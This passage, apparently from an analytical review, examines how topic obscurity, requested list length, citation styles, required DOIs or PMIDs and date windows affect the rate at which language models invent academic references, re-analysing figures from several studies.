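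Xu and colleagues also list the real work that models cited most often in each area, which gives a clue to what the prompts were about:

| Area | Unmatched share | Most frequently cited real work |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Libraries | 80.2% | *Digital Libraries* |
| Networking and Internet Architecture | 73.4% | A paper on energy-saving traffic routing in satellite networks |
| Emerging Technologies | 69.4% | A paper on a private 5G testbed |
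| Computational Engineering, Finance, and Science | 60.6% | A paper on a mathematical model of biofilms |
| Artificial Intelligence | 57.3% | The paper that introduced GPT-3 |
| Graphics | 32.5% | The paper that introduced NeRF, a method for rendering 3D scenes |
| General Literature | 31.5% | A landmark paper on generating images with diffusion models |
| Data Structures and Algorithms | 29.8% | *Introduction to Algorithms*, a standard textbook |
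| Computation and Language | 28.8% | The paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation |

The models were probably repeating the paper on satellite traffic routing named in the prompt, since a paper on that topic is unlikely to be the best-remembered work in computer networking. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they examined why all of Grok 4's references in Artificial Intelligence had failed. Most of those references combined parts of the example papers in the prompt.

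Judging by the titles alone, eight of the forty areas have a highly specialized paper like this at the top of their list. Besides the three in the table, they are Software Engineering, Human-Computer Interaction, Multimedia, Performance and Programming Languages. The unmatched share averaged 61% in these eight areas and 48% in the other 32. The real gap may be larger, because repeating the prompt's paper counts as a valid citation.

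This grouping is rough and was made after the fact, but it fits the idea that requests about small, specialized subjects draw more invented references. It also suggests that the area labels explain less than they appear to. General Literature does well, but its prompts seem to have been about a popular AI topic, since a diffusion paper tops its list. Many of the specialized papers also look recent, and Xu and colleagues found that references with later publication years failed more often.

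The gaps between models are as large as the gaps between areas. In Hardware Architecture, 99.2% of Grok 4's references failed, against 8.6% of DeepSeek's. Both models received the same requests about the same literature, so the size of that literature can't explain the difference. Some models may have learned that literature better than others, and some may also have followed this unusual prompt badly.

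### One model on fifty topics

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest view of how much a single model's rate of invented references can vary by topic. The researchers asked nine open-weight models for lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on fifty computer-science topics, in eight citation styles. The topics are fairly broad, such as graph neural networks, malware analysis and cloud computing. Each model produced about 240 references per topic.

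They break the results down by topic for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from Alibaba. Its titles were correct almost 0% of the time on some topics and more than 90% of the time on others, with an overall average between 40% and 46%, depending on the length of the list. A wrong title can still belong to a real paper, so these percentages don't directly give the share of invented references. But the model, request format and checking method were the same for every topic, so the differences are strong evidence that the topic matters. They don't show why some topics are harder.

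The highest and lowest topic scores are less reliable than 240 references per topic would suggest. Chen and colleagues repeated each request in eight styles, and models tend to give the same real papers each time. A topic's score may therefore depend on a few dozen distinct titles, and a handful of papers that the models recall well could push it close to 100%.

In a later part of the study, 76.3% of the same model's titles were correct on ten randomly chosen topics, compared with 45.8% on all fifty topics with lists of the same length. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of topics, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Even if accuracy varied widely between topics, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of ten random topics would usually fall within about 17 points of the average for all fifty. This one is 30 points away. The ten-topic run also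 used only two citation styles and had the model pick the most likely token at every step. The second setting may have helped, since Ivgi and colleagues found that less randomness led to fewer wrong answers to trivia questions.

The same arithmetic applies to Naser's comparison. With about 25 topics in each domain and the same assumed spread, the choice of topics could easily produce differences of eight or nine points between domains. The two-point gap between biomedicine and climate science is therefore little evidence that those domains differ. The gap of almost 24 points between structural engineering and AI is much harder to explain by chance.

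### Real papers that look invented

Obscure topics might also score badly because bibliographic databases cover them badly, so that automatic checks mistake more of their real papers for inventions.

Poor database coverage can't explain much of Linardon and colleagues' result, because they searched by hand, including in the journals. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by having a second model search the web for references they couldn't confirm in OpenAlex. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them.

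Xu and colleagues checked 400 of their unmatched references by hand and confirmed 392 as invalid. Of the other eight, only three were real papers that the databases indexed poorly. If 2% of all their unmatched references were real papers of this kind, and all of them fell in the ten areas with the worst results, correcting them would lower the rates in those areas by about four percentage points. That is much smaller than the 51-point gap between the best and worst areas.

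Garbled titles are a bigger concern. Xu and colleagues count a reference as invalid if its title differs from the closest real title by more than a word or two. Under this rule, as under Naser's strict cut-off, many garbled references count as invented, whereas Linardon and colleagues would usually have counted them as real works with errors.

Linardon and colleagues recorded these errors, so we can estimate how much the stricter rule would matter. Among GPT-4o's references to real works, the title was wrong in 4 of 64 for depression, 6 of 43 for binge eating disorder and 12 of 34 for body dysmorphic disorder. The table shows what would have happened if matching software had rejected all of these references.

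| Disorder | Invented share, checked by hand | Invented share if all title errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 6% | 12% |
| Binge eating disorder | 28% | 38% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 29% | 54% |

The right-hand column is an upper limit, since some of the errors were probably small enough to pass. But the gap between depression and body dysmorphic disorder could grow from 23 points to as much as 42. Automatic counts probably exaggerate the effect of obscure topics because they include garbled references along with invented ones, and both become more common as the topic becomes less familiar.

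The details of GPT-4o's real references show the same pattern. Every detail was correct in 64% of the real references on depression and 60% of those on binge eating disorder, but in only 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. (The paper's abstract gives 59% for body dysmorphic disorder, but the counts in the paper are 10 correct references out of 34.) The share of invented references was almost the same for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, so the two topics differed mainly in the accuracy of their real references. This is consistent with Niimi's finding that a model's memory is gradually weaker for less cited papers.

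The same objection applies to Naser's comparison of rates across domains, which uses only the strict cut-off. If near matches are more common in structural engineering than in AI, the gap in wholly invented references is smaller than 24 points.

### Literature size, age and exposure

Indexing and garbled titles can explain part of the measured effect, but Linardon and colleagues' hand-checked rates still rise from 6% to 28% or 29%. If that difference is real, something about less-studied topics must make their literature harder for models to recall.

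The size of a field's literature doesn't predict the results very well. Naser ranks biomedicine's literature between those of structural engineering and AI in size. That seems wrong, because biomedicine has one of the largest literatures of any field, with tens of millions of papers in PubMed. If size were decisive, biomedicine should have done better than AI, but its rate was 13 points worse. In Xu and colleagues' results, Artificial Intelligence (57.3%) did worse than Mathematical Software (35.0%), which is surely a much smaller area, although the choice of representative papers may have affected both.

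The size of a topic's literature might matter less than we'd expect, because a model that has to list twenty papers needs only twenty that it can recall accurately. Another hundred thousand that it can barely recall won't help. Size should matter most when a topic has fewer papers than the model has to list. Digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder may be close to that point if the list has to consist of trials, but a review can also cite background papers on the disorder and on digital treatment in general.

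The age of the literature may be part of the explanation. Recent papers have had less time to collect mentions, and some appeared after the model's training data ended, so a young topic can look like an obscure one. This could have affected the electric-vehicle prompt in the economics study and the specialized reviews of digital treatments. But it can't explain Naser's ranking, in which AI had the lowest rate of invented references by a wide margin. Many of the AI topics in that audit, such as retrieval-augmented generation and chain-of-thought reasoning, are only a few years old, while structural engineers have studied welded connections and masonry buildings for generations.

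The remaining factor is exposure, or how often text that developers could collect mentions a topic's papers. Open access seems to increase exposure. Of the citations Naser confirmed as real, 77% to 92% were to open-access works, depending on the model, whereas only about 50% to 55% of published papers are typically open access. The models with the lowest hallucination rates also had the highest open-access shares.

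This comparison has a weakness, because confirmed citations come disproportionately from AI, where most papers are free to read. A model could show a high open-access share because its citations were confirmed more often in AI than in other domains. A fairer test would compare open and paywalled papers within the same domain, with similar citation counts.

Paywalls matter even though a paper's title, authors and journal are public, probably because most mentions of a paper are in the reference lists of later papers. When a field publishes openly, those lists enter the training text, and the same references appear there hundreds of times. Paywalls hide many of these repetitions. A structural engineering paper with 300 citations could therefore appear in the training text as rarely as an AI paper with far fewer.

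## Does asking for more references raise the share that is invented?

A model's exposure to a topic affects how many works it can recall. If a user requests more references than the model can recall, a longer list should contain a larger share of inventions. Few researchers have varied the requested count, and their results conflict. In one experiment, nine open-weight models all got a smaller share of titles right as their lists grew from five references to fifteen. In another, thirteen mostly larger models did about equally well on average with lists of ten and thirty references.

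### Lists of five, ten and fifteen

Chen and colleagues ran the cleaner of these experiments. Each model worked on the same topics in the same citation styles at all three lengths, so easier topics at one length can't explain a difference. Each model produced about 12,000 references, which is what full lists would give (50 topics × 8 styles × 30 references), so the models seem to have delivered roughly as many as the prompts requested.

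For each length, Chen and colleagues report how often the models got the title, authors, year, venue and DOI right. Of these, title accuracy comes closest to measuring whether the cited work exists. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got more DOIs right (about 54%) than titles, so some of its references with wrong titles apparently pointed to real papers.

The table shows title accuracy for six of the nine models. The figures in brackets give the equivalent average number of correct titles per list, assuming every list was full.

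| Model | 5 references | 10 references | 15 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 55.2% (2.8) | 43.1% (4.3) | 34.4% (5.2) |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 52.7% (2.6) | 42.5% (4.3) | 34.1% (5.1) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.8% (2.3) | 43.4% (4.3) | 40.2% (6.0) |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 44.8% (2.2) | 37.0% (3.7) | 31.2% (4.7) |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.1% (2.0) | 31.6% (3.2) | 29.1% (4.4) |
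| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0% (1.1) | 12.7% (1.3) | 10.9% (1.6) |
| Average of all nine models | 44.7% (2.2) | 35.6% (3.6) | 30.1% (4.5) |

Title accuracy fell at both steps for all nine models. These results are not fully independent, because seven of the nine are Qwen models or were built from them, and all nine worked on the same topics. Still, eighteen declines out of eighteen are very unlikely to be due to chance.

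The size of the fall varied between models. From five references to fifteen, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost less than 6 percentage points, while the base version of Qwen3-30B lost almost 25. As a result, the ranking of the models depends on the length of the list, which a benchmark that used only short lists would not show. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct ranks fourth of the nine models with five references but first with fifteen.

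One possible reason is that the Qwen3 models can cite the best-known papers on each topic about as accurately as rival models, or more so, but can cite fewer of the lesser-known ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen2.5-32B uses all of its parameters. Chen and colleagues don't test whether this difference affects accuracy on longer lists.

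### More real works, more wrong ones

The numbers in brackets rise from left to right in every row. A user who requests fifteen references instead of five therefore gets more correct titles, even though they make up a smaller share of the list.

Most of the extra entries are wrong, though. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, entries six to ten add about one and a half correct titles, and entries eleven to fifteen add less than one. Going from five references to fifteen adds 2.4 correct titles and 7.6 wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same change adds 3.7 correct titles and 6.3 wrong ones.

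Whether a longer list is worth requesting depends on what the user does with it. A user who looks up every entry will find more real papers, but will also have more failed searches. If the user instead pastes the list into a manuscript without checking it, the manuscript will contain many more false references.

These counts of correct titles may also be too high. Chen and colleagues label each reference separately, so a real paper that a model lists twice presumably counts as two correct titles. Repeats could become common in the longer lists, as they did in Ivgi and colleagues' trivia experiment.

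Asking for a longer list does not always produce more references that are fully correct. Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct averaged between 0.25 and 0.29 fully correct references per list at all three lengths. Its lists of fifteen contained more real titles than its lists of five, but hardly any more references that a user could copy without correction.

### Are the early entries worse in a longer list?

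A longer list could have a lower share of correct titles for two reasons. The model might write the same first five entries as it would for a shorter list and then add worse ones, or the larger request might make all the entries worse. If only the added entries are worse, a user can request a long list and keep the top of it, but that won't work if the early entries are worse too.

Chen and colleagues calculated the error rate at each position in the list, pooling results from all nine models and all three lengths. The first two references were clearly the most accurate. The error rate jumped at the third and stayed about the same to the end. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models use up their most reliably memorized references early.

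*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) sets out three hypotheses about why longer answers are less accurate. The first is error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones. The second is that staying accurate gets harder as the model has more preceding text to take into account. The third is facts exhaustion, in which the model runs out of its more reliable knowledge as the answer gets longer and has to add details it is less sure of. The recallable-works model is a version of this third hypothesis.

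The amount of preceding text can't explain the jump at the third reference, because the model has written only two references by then. Error propagation is harder to rule out. It should make errors cluster within lists, but a hard topic would do the same, because the model would get most entries wrong from the start.

None of the three hypotheses predicts that the first entry will be worse in a longer list. When the model starts the list, the requests differ only in the number in the prompt. That number could still affect the first entry, for example if a model asked for fifteen references starts with general textbooks instead of the most famous papers.

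A small calculation, which is not in Chen and colleagues' paper, shows how much of the fall the added entries could explain by themselves. Suppose that each of the first two titles is correct with probability a and each later title with probability b, whatever the length of the list. The expected share of correct titles in a list of N is then

(2a + (N − 2)b) / N

For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the results at five and fifteen references give a = 58% and b = 37%. The formula then predicts 41.6% at ten references, and the observed figure is 43.4%. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a is 62% and b is 24%, and the formula predicts 31.6% at ten references, exactly as observed. Two free values can fit almost any two results, so only the prediction at ten references tests the formula. Still, both models could have written equally good early entries at every length, with the fall coming entirely from the weaker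 entries that follow.

The formula fails for both versions of Qwen3-30B because their accuracy falls too steeply to fit constant accuracy after the second entry. To match their results, the first two titles would have to be correct 102% of the time for the instruct version and 112% for the base version. Either later entries keep getting less accurate, or longer requests make the early ones less accurate.

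If the accuracy of the early entries doesn't depend on the length of the list, the table implies that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct got about 55% of titles right in places one to five, 31% in places six to ten and 17% in places eleven to fifteen. Each group is a little over half as accurate as the one before. A model that gradually runs out of works it can recall would produce this steady decline. If the decline continued at the same rate, even an endless list would contain only about six correct titles per topic.

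The plateau that Chen and colleagues describe may occur because many topics have one or two landmark papers that a model recalls well and a large number of others that it recalls about equally badly. Gradual exhaustion explains the plateau poorly, because it should make the tenth entry clearly worse than the fourth. A sudden end to recall doesn't explain it either, because the models still got many of the later titles right.

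The plateau is also hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. By the same reasoning as for Qwen3, the nine models together got 45% of titles right in the first five places, 27% in the next five and 19% in the last five. One possible explanation is that the position analysis covers fields other than titles. Author names were wrong in almost nine out of ten references, so they had little room to get worse.

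Comparing the first five entries in lists of fifteen with the entries in lists of five would settle much of this question, but pooling the three list lengths hides that comparison.

### Lists of ten, twenty and thirty

The main evidence against a length effect comes from the thirteen models that Xu and colleagues tested. For each model and area of computer science, they collected the same total number of references at every length, using twelve requests for ten, six for twenty and four for thirty. Averaged over the models, the share of references that they couldn't match to a real title was almost identical at the three lengths:

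| Model | 10 references | 20 references | 30 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 15.3% | 13.3% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 20.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-3 | 24.4% | 23.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 60.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini | 59.7% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| ERNIE | 75.5% | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| Average of all thirteen models | 53.3% | 53.1% | 53.7% |

For ten of the thirteen models, the three rates differed by less than 3 points, a difference that chance could produce. Eight models had a slightly lower rate at thirty references than at ten. Only GPT-5 had a large increase, though its rate fell a little between twenty and thirty.

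Xu and colleagues dropped answers that their software couldn't read, but these missing answers can't explain why so little changed. Claude Sonnet 4 returned a usable answer to every request, and its rate of invented references also fell slightly. For another model, Seed, less than 40% of the requested references were usable. If its long lists failed more often than its short ones, Seed's rates at different lengths aren't comparable.

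Xu and colleagues conclude that invented references reflect the limits of what models know about the literature, not how many references they have to produce. But these explanations overlap, because a model with limited knowledge should eventually run out of real references as the list grows. It is therefore surprising that the share of invented references stayed flat between ten and thirty.

Part of the explanation may be that even the shortest of these lists was long. In the calculation for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, extra entries lower the share of correct titles most when the list is short, because the two good entries at the top then make up a large part of it. The formula predicts 41.6% correct titles in a list of ten, 39.5% in a list of twenty and 38.8% in a list of thirty. A fall of less than 3 points would be easy to miss in one model's results, though an average over thirteen models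 should show some trace of it.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's steeper decline would have been much easier to see. If it continued at the same rate, the model's title accuracy would drop from 43% at ten references to about 20% at thirty. Of the thirteen models, only GPT-5 shows anything comparable, so most larger models probably don't follow this pattern.

Averaging over forty areas could also hide an effect of list length. In lists of thirty, an average of about 24 of Claude Sonnet 4's titles matched real works, so in most areas it could clearly produce more than ten real references. Yet 23% of its references failed even in lists of ten. Those failures must be concentrated in certain areas, such as Digital Libraries, where 97% of its references failed. A longer list can hardly raise the failure rate in such an area, and it doesn't raise it where the model can produce far more than thirty real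 references. Only the areas in between can show an effect of length, and there may have been few of them.

Some invented references also have little to do with running out of real ones. A model that builds false references from the papers named in the prompt, as Grok 4 did, can invent a high share of its list whether the list is short or long.

GPT-5's increase is hard to interpret because its overall rate was 16 points higher in the half of the requests that had web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the published rates for each length combine the two halves. The jump between ten and twenty references could therefore come mainly from requests with search, which would make it weak evidence of how much GPT-5 can recall.

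### Surveys with eight references

A third experiment compares smaller numbers of references, but it changes the writing task as well. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models 144 questions from fields ranging from medicine to the humanities, many of the form "What evidence supports...". The models had no search access and always picked the most likely next token. In the baseline condition, they wrote one academic paragraph with exactly five references. In the survey condition, they wrote an overview of related work, organised into three or four categories of approach, with eight references. Three further conditions bring the study's total to 17,443 references.

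Software compared each reference with records in Crossref and Semantic Scholar and gave it a similarity score from 0 to 1, based mostly on the title. References scoring at least 0.85 counted as existing, those from 0.60 up to 0.85 as unresolved, and the rest as fabricated. Zhao, Tang and Qian then checked 100 references by hand. The software was right about 31 of the 32 it labelled existing and 29 of the 33 it labelled fabricated. The researchers judged 16 of the 35 unresolved references to be fabricated and 4 to be real, while the other 15 remained unclear.

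Between 36% and 56% of references in the two conditions were unresolved. The estimated invented share in the table is the share labelled fabricated plus 16/35 of the unresolved share, the same adjustment Zhao, Tang and Qian use to test the sensitivity of their results. The last column is the share of references that exist multiplied by the number delivered, which averaged between 7.3 and 8.0 in the survey condition.

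| Model | Existing share, 5 → 8 requested | Estimated invented share, 5 → 8 requested | Existing works per answer, 5 → 8 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% → 47.5% | 37% → 33% | 1.9 → 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 20.3% | 50% → 53% | 1.2 → 1.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% → 3.8% | 63% → 68% | 0.34 → 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% → 2.0% | 66% → 74% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

The share of Claude Sonnet's references that exist rose by 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 16. GPT-4o's share fell slightly, but that could easily be chance. The two smaller models' shares fell by 3 and 7 points, and both drops were statistically significant. Zhao, Tang and Qian suggest that Claude Sonnet improved because it had enough real references to draw on.

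Claude Sonnet's result would fit the recallable-works model if its share of existing works had held steady, but an increase needs a further explanation. Adding entries to an unchanged list can raise that share only if the new entries are more often real than the old ones. If the first five references had stayed the same, about 63% of the three extra ones would have had to be existing works, compared with 38% of the first five.

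The change of task probably explains this. A question about the evidence for a specific claim calls for papers on that claim, whereas a survey can also include the best-known work in the surrounding field. The survey prompt asked Claude Sonnet for more references, but it probably also let the model use more of the papers it remembered. If so, the baseline result shows how much the scope of a question matters, because Claude Sonnet named almost four existing works per question in a survey but fewer than two in a list of five.

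Qwen 2.5-14B's result is just as hard to explain by length. Its answers contained more references in the survey condition but only a third as many existing works. Running out of works to recall can't cause that drop, because works already listed stay in the list. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, going from five references to ten raised the average number of correct titles from 2.0 to 3.2 for what appears to be the same model. The topics and checking methods differ, but the comparison suggests that the survey task reduced this model's accuracy more than the three additional references did. Perhaps organising the answer into categories led it to produce a reference to fit each category, even when it couldn't recall a real one.

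Zhao, Tang and Qian chose eight references for the survey because five would have left fewer than two for each category. This made the survey more realistic but mixed the effect of the task with the effect of the list's length. A baseline prompt with eight references would have separated the two.

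## Do required citation styles, identifiers and date ranges raise the invented share?

People who ask a chatbot for a certain number of references often add other requirements, such as APA style, a DOI for every entry, or only papers from the last five years. A citation style changes only the layout of each reference. Requiring a DOI gives the model one more detail to get right but rules out almost none of the papers it could otherwise cite. A date range rules out real papers, often including the ones the model remembers best.

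Under the recallable-works model, requiring a date range should therefore raise the invented share far more than requiring a citation style or identifier. The experiments mostly fit this prediction, although the evidence on identifiers lacks a proper comparison.

### Citation styles

Chen and colleagues compared eight styles: APA, MLA, Chicago, Harvard, Vancouver, IEEE, ACM and AMA. Their nine models produced about 13,500 references in each style. The error rate for any one detail, such as the title or the year, differed by less than 4 percentage points between any two styles. For example, author names were wrong in 86% of AMA references and 89% of APA references.

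None of these differences was statistically significant. The DOI came closest (p = .058), but with five details tested, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Even if a 4-point difference were real, it would be far smaller than the effect of the topic, which moved one model's title accuracy from almost 0% to more than 90%.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary bibliographies, because the models didn't write any. Every answer had to fit a JSON schema, a fixed template with separate slots for title, authors, venue, year and DOI. The prompt named a citation style, but the template already determined much of what distinguishes styles, including the order of the elements.

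The order of a reference's details might matter in free text, because a language model writes from left to right. An APA reference starts with the authors, which these models got wrong more often than any other detail. A model that starts with the wrong names might then write a title to suit them. The template lists the title first, so a well-remembered title could help the model recall the rest. This is speculation, and testing it would require models to write free text in several styles. Chen and colleagues do show that naming a style in the prompt does little or no harm by itself.

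### Requiring an identifier

An article in Times Higher Education advises researchers who use AI in literature reviews to require DOIs and use them to verify every reference. This makes checking quicker, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model will invent fewer references.

In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) required a different identifier, the PMID, which is the number PubMed gives each record. In April 2023 they had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers for a general audience, covering prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities in ten fields, from oncology to mental health. Each paper had to cite at least three works indexed in Medline, the main component of PubMed, and give their PMIDs.

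Two researchers searched for all 115 references that ChatGPT produced. They classed 54 (47%) as fabricated, 53 (46%) as real works with errors, and 8 (7%) as real and fully accurate. The PMID was wrong most often, in 93% of references, while volume and page numbers were each wrong in 64%.

The 93% corresponds to 107 references, all but the eight fully accurate ones. ChatGPT therefore gave the wrong PMID for all 53 real works with errors. For one of these, it gave the right authors, title and journal, but the wrong year, volume, pages and PMID.

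PMIDs are hard to recall because they are serial numbers, unrelated to a paper's title or subject. A model can get one right only if it has memorized the digits. Requiring PMIDs therefore introduces errors into many otherwise correct references, even though the cited works exist.

Based on the published percentages, the PMID could have been the only error in at most 33 references. Volume numbers were wrong in 74 references, so even if these included all 54 fabricated ones, at least 20 real works had the wrong volume. If the researchers had ignored PMIDs, between 7% and 36% of the references would have counted as fully accurate, but the fabricated share would still have been 47%.

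Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that accuracy might have been better without the PMID requirement. That is very plausible for errors in real references, but we can't tell from their study whether the requirement also led to more inventions, because every prompt included it. It could have increased inventions if the model passed over real papers whose PMIDs it couldn't recall, or reduced them if the model favoured famous papers whose PMIDs appeared often in its training data.

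How often models get a required identifier right also depends on the model. In lists of fifteen references, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 53.5% of its DOIs right, while the other eight models that Chen and colleagues tested ranged from 6% to 30%. Their template had a slot for a DOI in every reference, so they have no comparison without identifiers either.

### Working DOIs on invented references

A reference can be invented even if its DOI works. In Linardon and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented references led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Anyone who checked only whether the links worked would have accepted those 21 references.

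The way publishers number their articles makes it likely that an invented DOI will belong to a real article. The DOI of the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 10.7759/cureus.39238, consists of the publisher's prefix, the journal's name and a running number. A model that has learned this pattern can easily write a new DOI in the same form, and many of the possible numbers belong to other articles in the journal. Invented PMIDs are even more likely to match a real record, since PubMed has already assigned most of the numbers in its range.

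Rejecting a reference just because its DOI fails is also a mistake. Tay doesn't count a reference with a slightly wrong year as a ghost, and an otherwise accurate reference with a dead DOI shouldn't count as one either. A title search will usually find the paper.

spinellis.gr's *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* recommends that journals and conferences check the references in submitted papers against the details that publishers registered for their DOIs. Software would fetch the registered details and measure how closely each written reference matches them. This comparison is necessary because an AI system could obtain the correct details for a DOI and still write a false reference beside it.

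### When models leave DOIs out

Zhao, Tang and Qian were studying something else, but one of their conditions came close to testing what happens without DOIs. They told the four models they tested not to claim access to memorized training documents, as the operator of a commercial writing assistant might. The models then often omitted the DOI or wrote "n/a". LLaMA 3.1-8B did this most, and the share of its references with a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points.

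The share of references the software could confirm as existing fell slightly for all four models. It fell from 38.1% to 34.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 17.5% for GPT-4o. The declines for GPT-4o and LLaMA were only just statistically significant, and the other two were not significant. Zhao, Tang and Qian attribute part of the change to the checking method. They argue that the software moved some real papers from "existing" to "unresolved" because it had no DOI to look up.

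This explanation is doubtful. The software also searched for each title, and its similarity score doesn't include the DOI, so a real paper cited with an accurate title should usually have scored just as well without a DOI. LLaMA dropped the most DOIs, yet its unresolved share fell from 56.3% to 55.7%, while its fabricated share rose from 36.9% to 39.8%.

If we count 16 in every 35 unresolved references as invented, as we did when comparing five and eight references, the estimated invented share rises by about 5 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 2 to 3 points for Claude Sonnet and LLaMA, but falls by about 1 point for Qwen 2.5-14B. The instruction may have caused these small changes. We see no sign in them that models invent fewer references when they supply fewer DOIs.

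### Date windows

Some requirements reduce the number of eligible works. The Medline condition in the ChatGPT study did this, as does Times Higher Education's recommendation to restrict answers to journals in major databases. A date range can exclude most of the papers a model remembers, but database requirements probably exclude few of them, because well-known papers tend to be in the major databases.

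Zhao, Tang and Qian tested the effect of date limits by adding a strict range of publication years to their baseline prompt for five references. Every range ended in 2025, and the median range spanned five years.

The table shows the results without and with a date window. The estimated invented share uses the same adjustment for unresolved references as before.

| Model | Existing share | Labelled fabricated | Estimated invented share | Existing works per answer |
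|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% → 11.9% | 15.7% → 34.7% | 37% → 59% | 1.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 1.9% | 28.1% → 45.1% | 50% → 69% | 1.2 → 0.1 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% → 1.1% | 36.9% → 39.4% | 63% → 67% | 0.34 → 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% → 1.4% | 44.2% → 45.5% | 66% → 70% | 0.45 → 0.07 |

The existing share fell sharply for all four models, and each decline was statistically significant. With a date window, GPT-4o gave about one confirmed reference for every ten questions. The two smaller models lost fewer percentage points because they started with so few confirmed references.

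The models nearly always gave a year within the required range, with at most 2.6% of any model's references falling outside it. Writing a permitted year is much easier than recalling a real paper from that year. Software that checked only the dates would therefore have approved almost all of these references.

The models may instead have cited real older papers and changed the year to fit. We can test this with the scoring formula, which gives 0.60 for a correct title, 0.20 for authors, 0.15 for the year and 0.05 for the venue. A real paper with only the year wrong would score 0.85, just enough to count as existing. If the model also got the venue or some of the authors wrong, the paper would drop to "unresolved". But if its title was correct and the databases included it, it couldn't score below 0.60, the cut-off for "fabricated".

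Changed years can therefore explain some of the growth in unresolved references, but not the growth in fabricated ones. The fabricated share rose by 19 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 17 for GPT-4o, which accounts for most of the fall in their shares of existing references. The date window seems to have made both models invent more references.

The recallable-works model predicts that requiring a date range raises the invented share. Suppose a language model can recall twelve works on a topic, two of them published within the range. It can answer a request for five references entirely from memory if any date is allowed, but with the date range it has only two real references to offer and invents the other three, so the invented share rises from 0% to 60%.

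Because all the windows ended in 2025, the experiment can't separate the harm caused by restricting dates from the harm caused by choosing recent years. Recent papers are harder to recall, and a model whose training data end in 2023 can't recall anything from the last two years of a window from 2021 to 2025. A window such as 1995 to 2005 would exclude just as many papers without requiring recent ones. The more models improved with that window, the more of the harm we could attribute to recency rather than to the restriction itself.

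### Recent papers and influential ones

Naser also compared two requests given to the ten models on the same topics. The first was for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025, and the second was for the most important and influential papers, with no date range.

At the strict cut-off, 74.1% of references failed with the "recent" prompt and 55.0% with the "influential" prompt. The failure rate was higher with the "recent" prompt in all ten models, and the gap ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout.

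Both rates are above the 42% for the whole dataset, probably because they leave out the answers in which models chose from a supplied list. The comparison also seems to leave out some of the citations models made from memory. Its chi-squared statistic, which grows with the number of observations, corresponds to about 23,000 citations if the two prompts produced similar numbers, but the whole dataset contains 29,028 citations that failed the strict test. The comparison may count repeated titles only once, which would make both rates higher than a user would see, because repeated titles are mostly real.

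The 19-point gap is still convincing evidence that the wording matters, because every model showed a gap in the same direction. It is harder to tell which prompt caused it. Asking for influential papers directs a model to the works it can cite most accurately, so this prompt may have lowered the invented share as much as the date range raised it. A prompt that only asked for papers on the topic would have provided a neutral baseline, as in Zhao, Tang and Qian's experiment.

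The strict cut-off may also exaggerate the gap. A recent paper often exists as both a preprint and a journal article, sometimes with different years or slightly different titles. A citation that mixes up the two versions could lose enough points to fail, even though the paper is real.

An earlier result is only weak evidence against an effect of date ranges. Among the ChatGPT papers that Bhattacharyya and colleagues examined, those on "recent advances" had 34% of their references fabricated, compared with 36% for prevention and 66% for healthcare disparities. But the prompt for recent advances set no publication dates, so ChatGPT could cite older papers, and each group had only 35 to 44 references. The result does suggest that the word "recent" in a prompt need not raise the fabricated share when older papers are allowed.

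### Why invented references carry recent dates

Xu and colleagues found no matching real title for 27.6% of the references that models dated to 2000. The share rose steadily for later years and reached 98.8% for 2025. The prompts didn't set any dates, so the models chose the years themselves and made up the year on each invented reference. The figures therefore don't measure the effect of requesting papers from a particular year.

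Suppose a model lists 100 references, of which 50 are real and spread evenly over 25 years, or two per year. It invents the other 50 and dates them all within the last five years, or ten per year. The invented share is then 0% for the first 20 years and 83% for the last five, even though the model recalls recent papers as well as old ones.

Models might well tend to give invented citations recent dates, especially since many of the example papers in the prompts look recent. The steep rise in the invented share could therefore come partly from this tendency and partly from how few recent papers models can recall.

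The number of real references, which rose from 2015 to 2020 and then declined, helps to separate these explanations. Computer scientists published more papers each year after 2020, so the number should have kept growing if the models had recalled new papers as reliably as older ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the end of the training data. That must explain the near-total failure for 2025, since the models came out between December 2024 and September 2025. It explains the start of the decline less well, because the training data probably included papers from 2021 and 2022. Those papers had probably collected fewer mentions than older ones.

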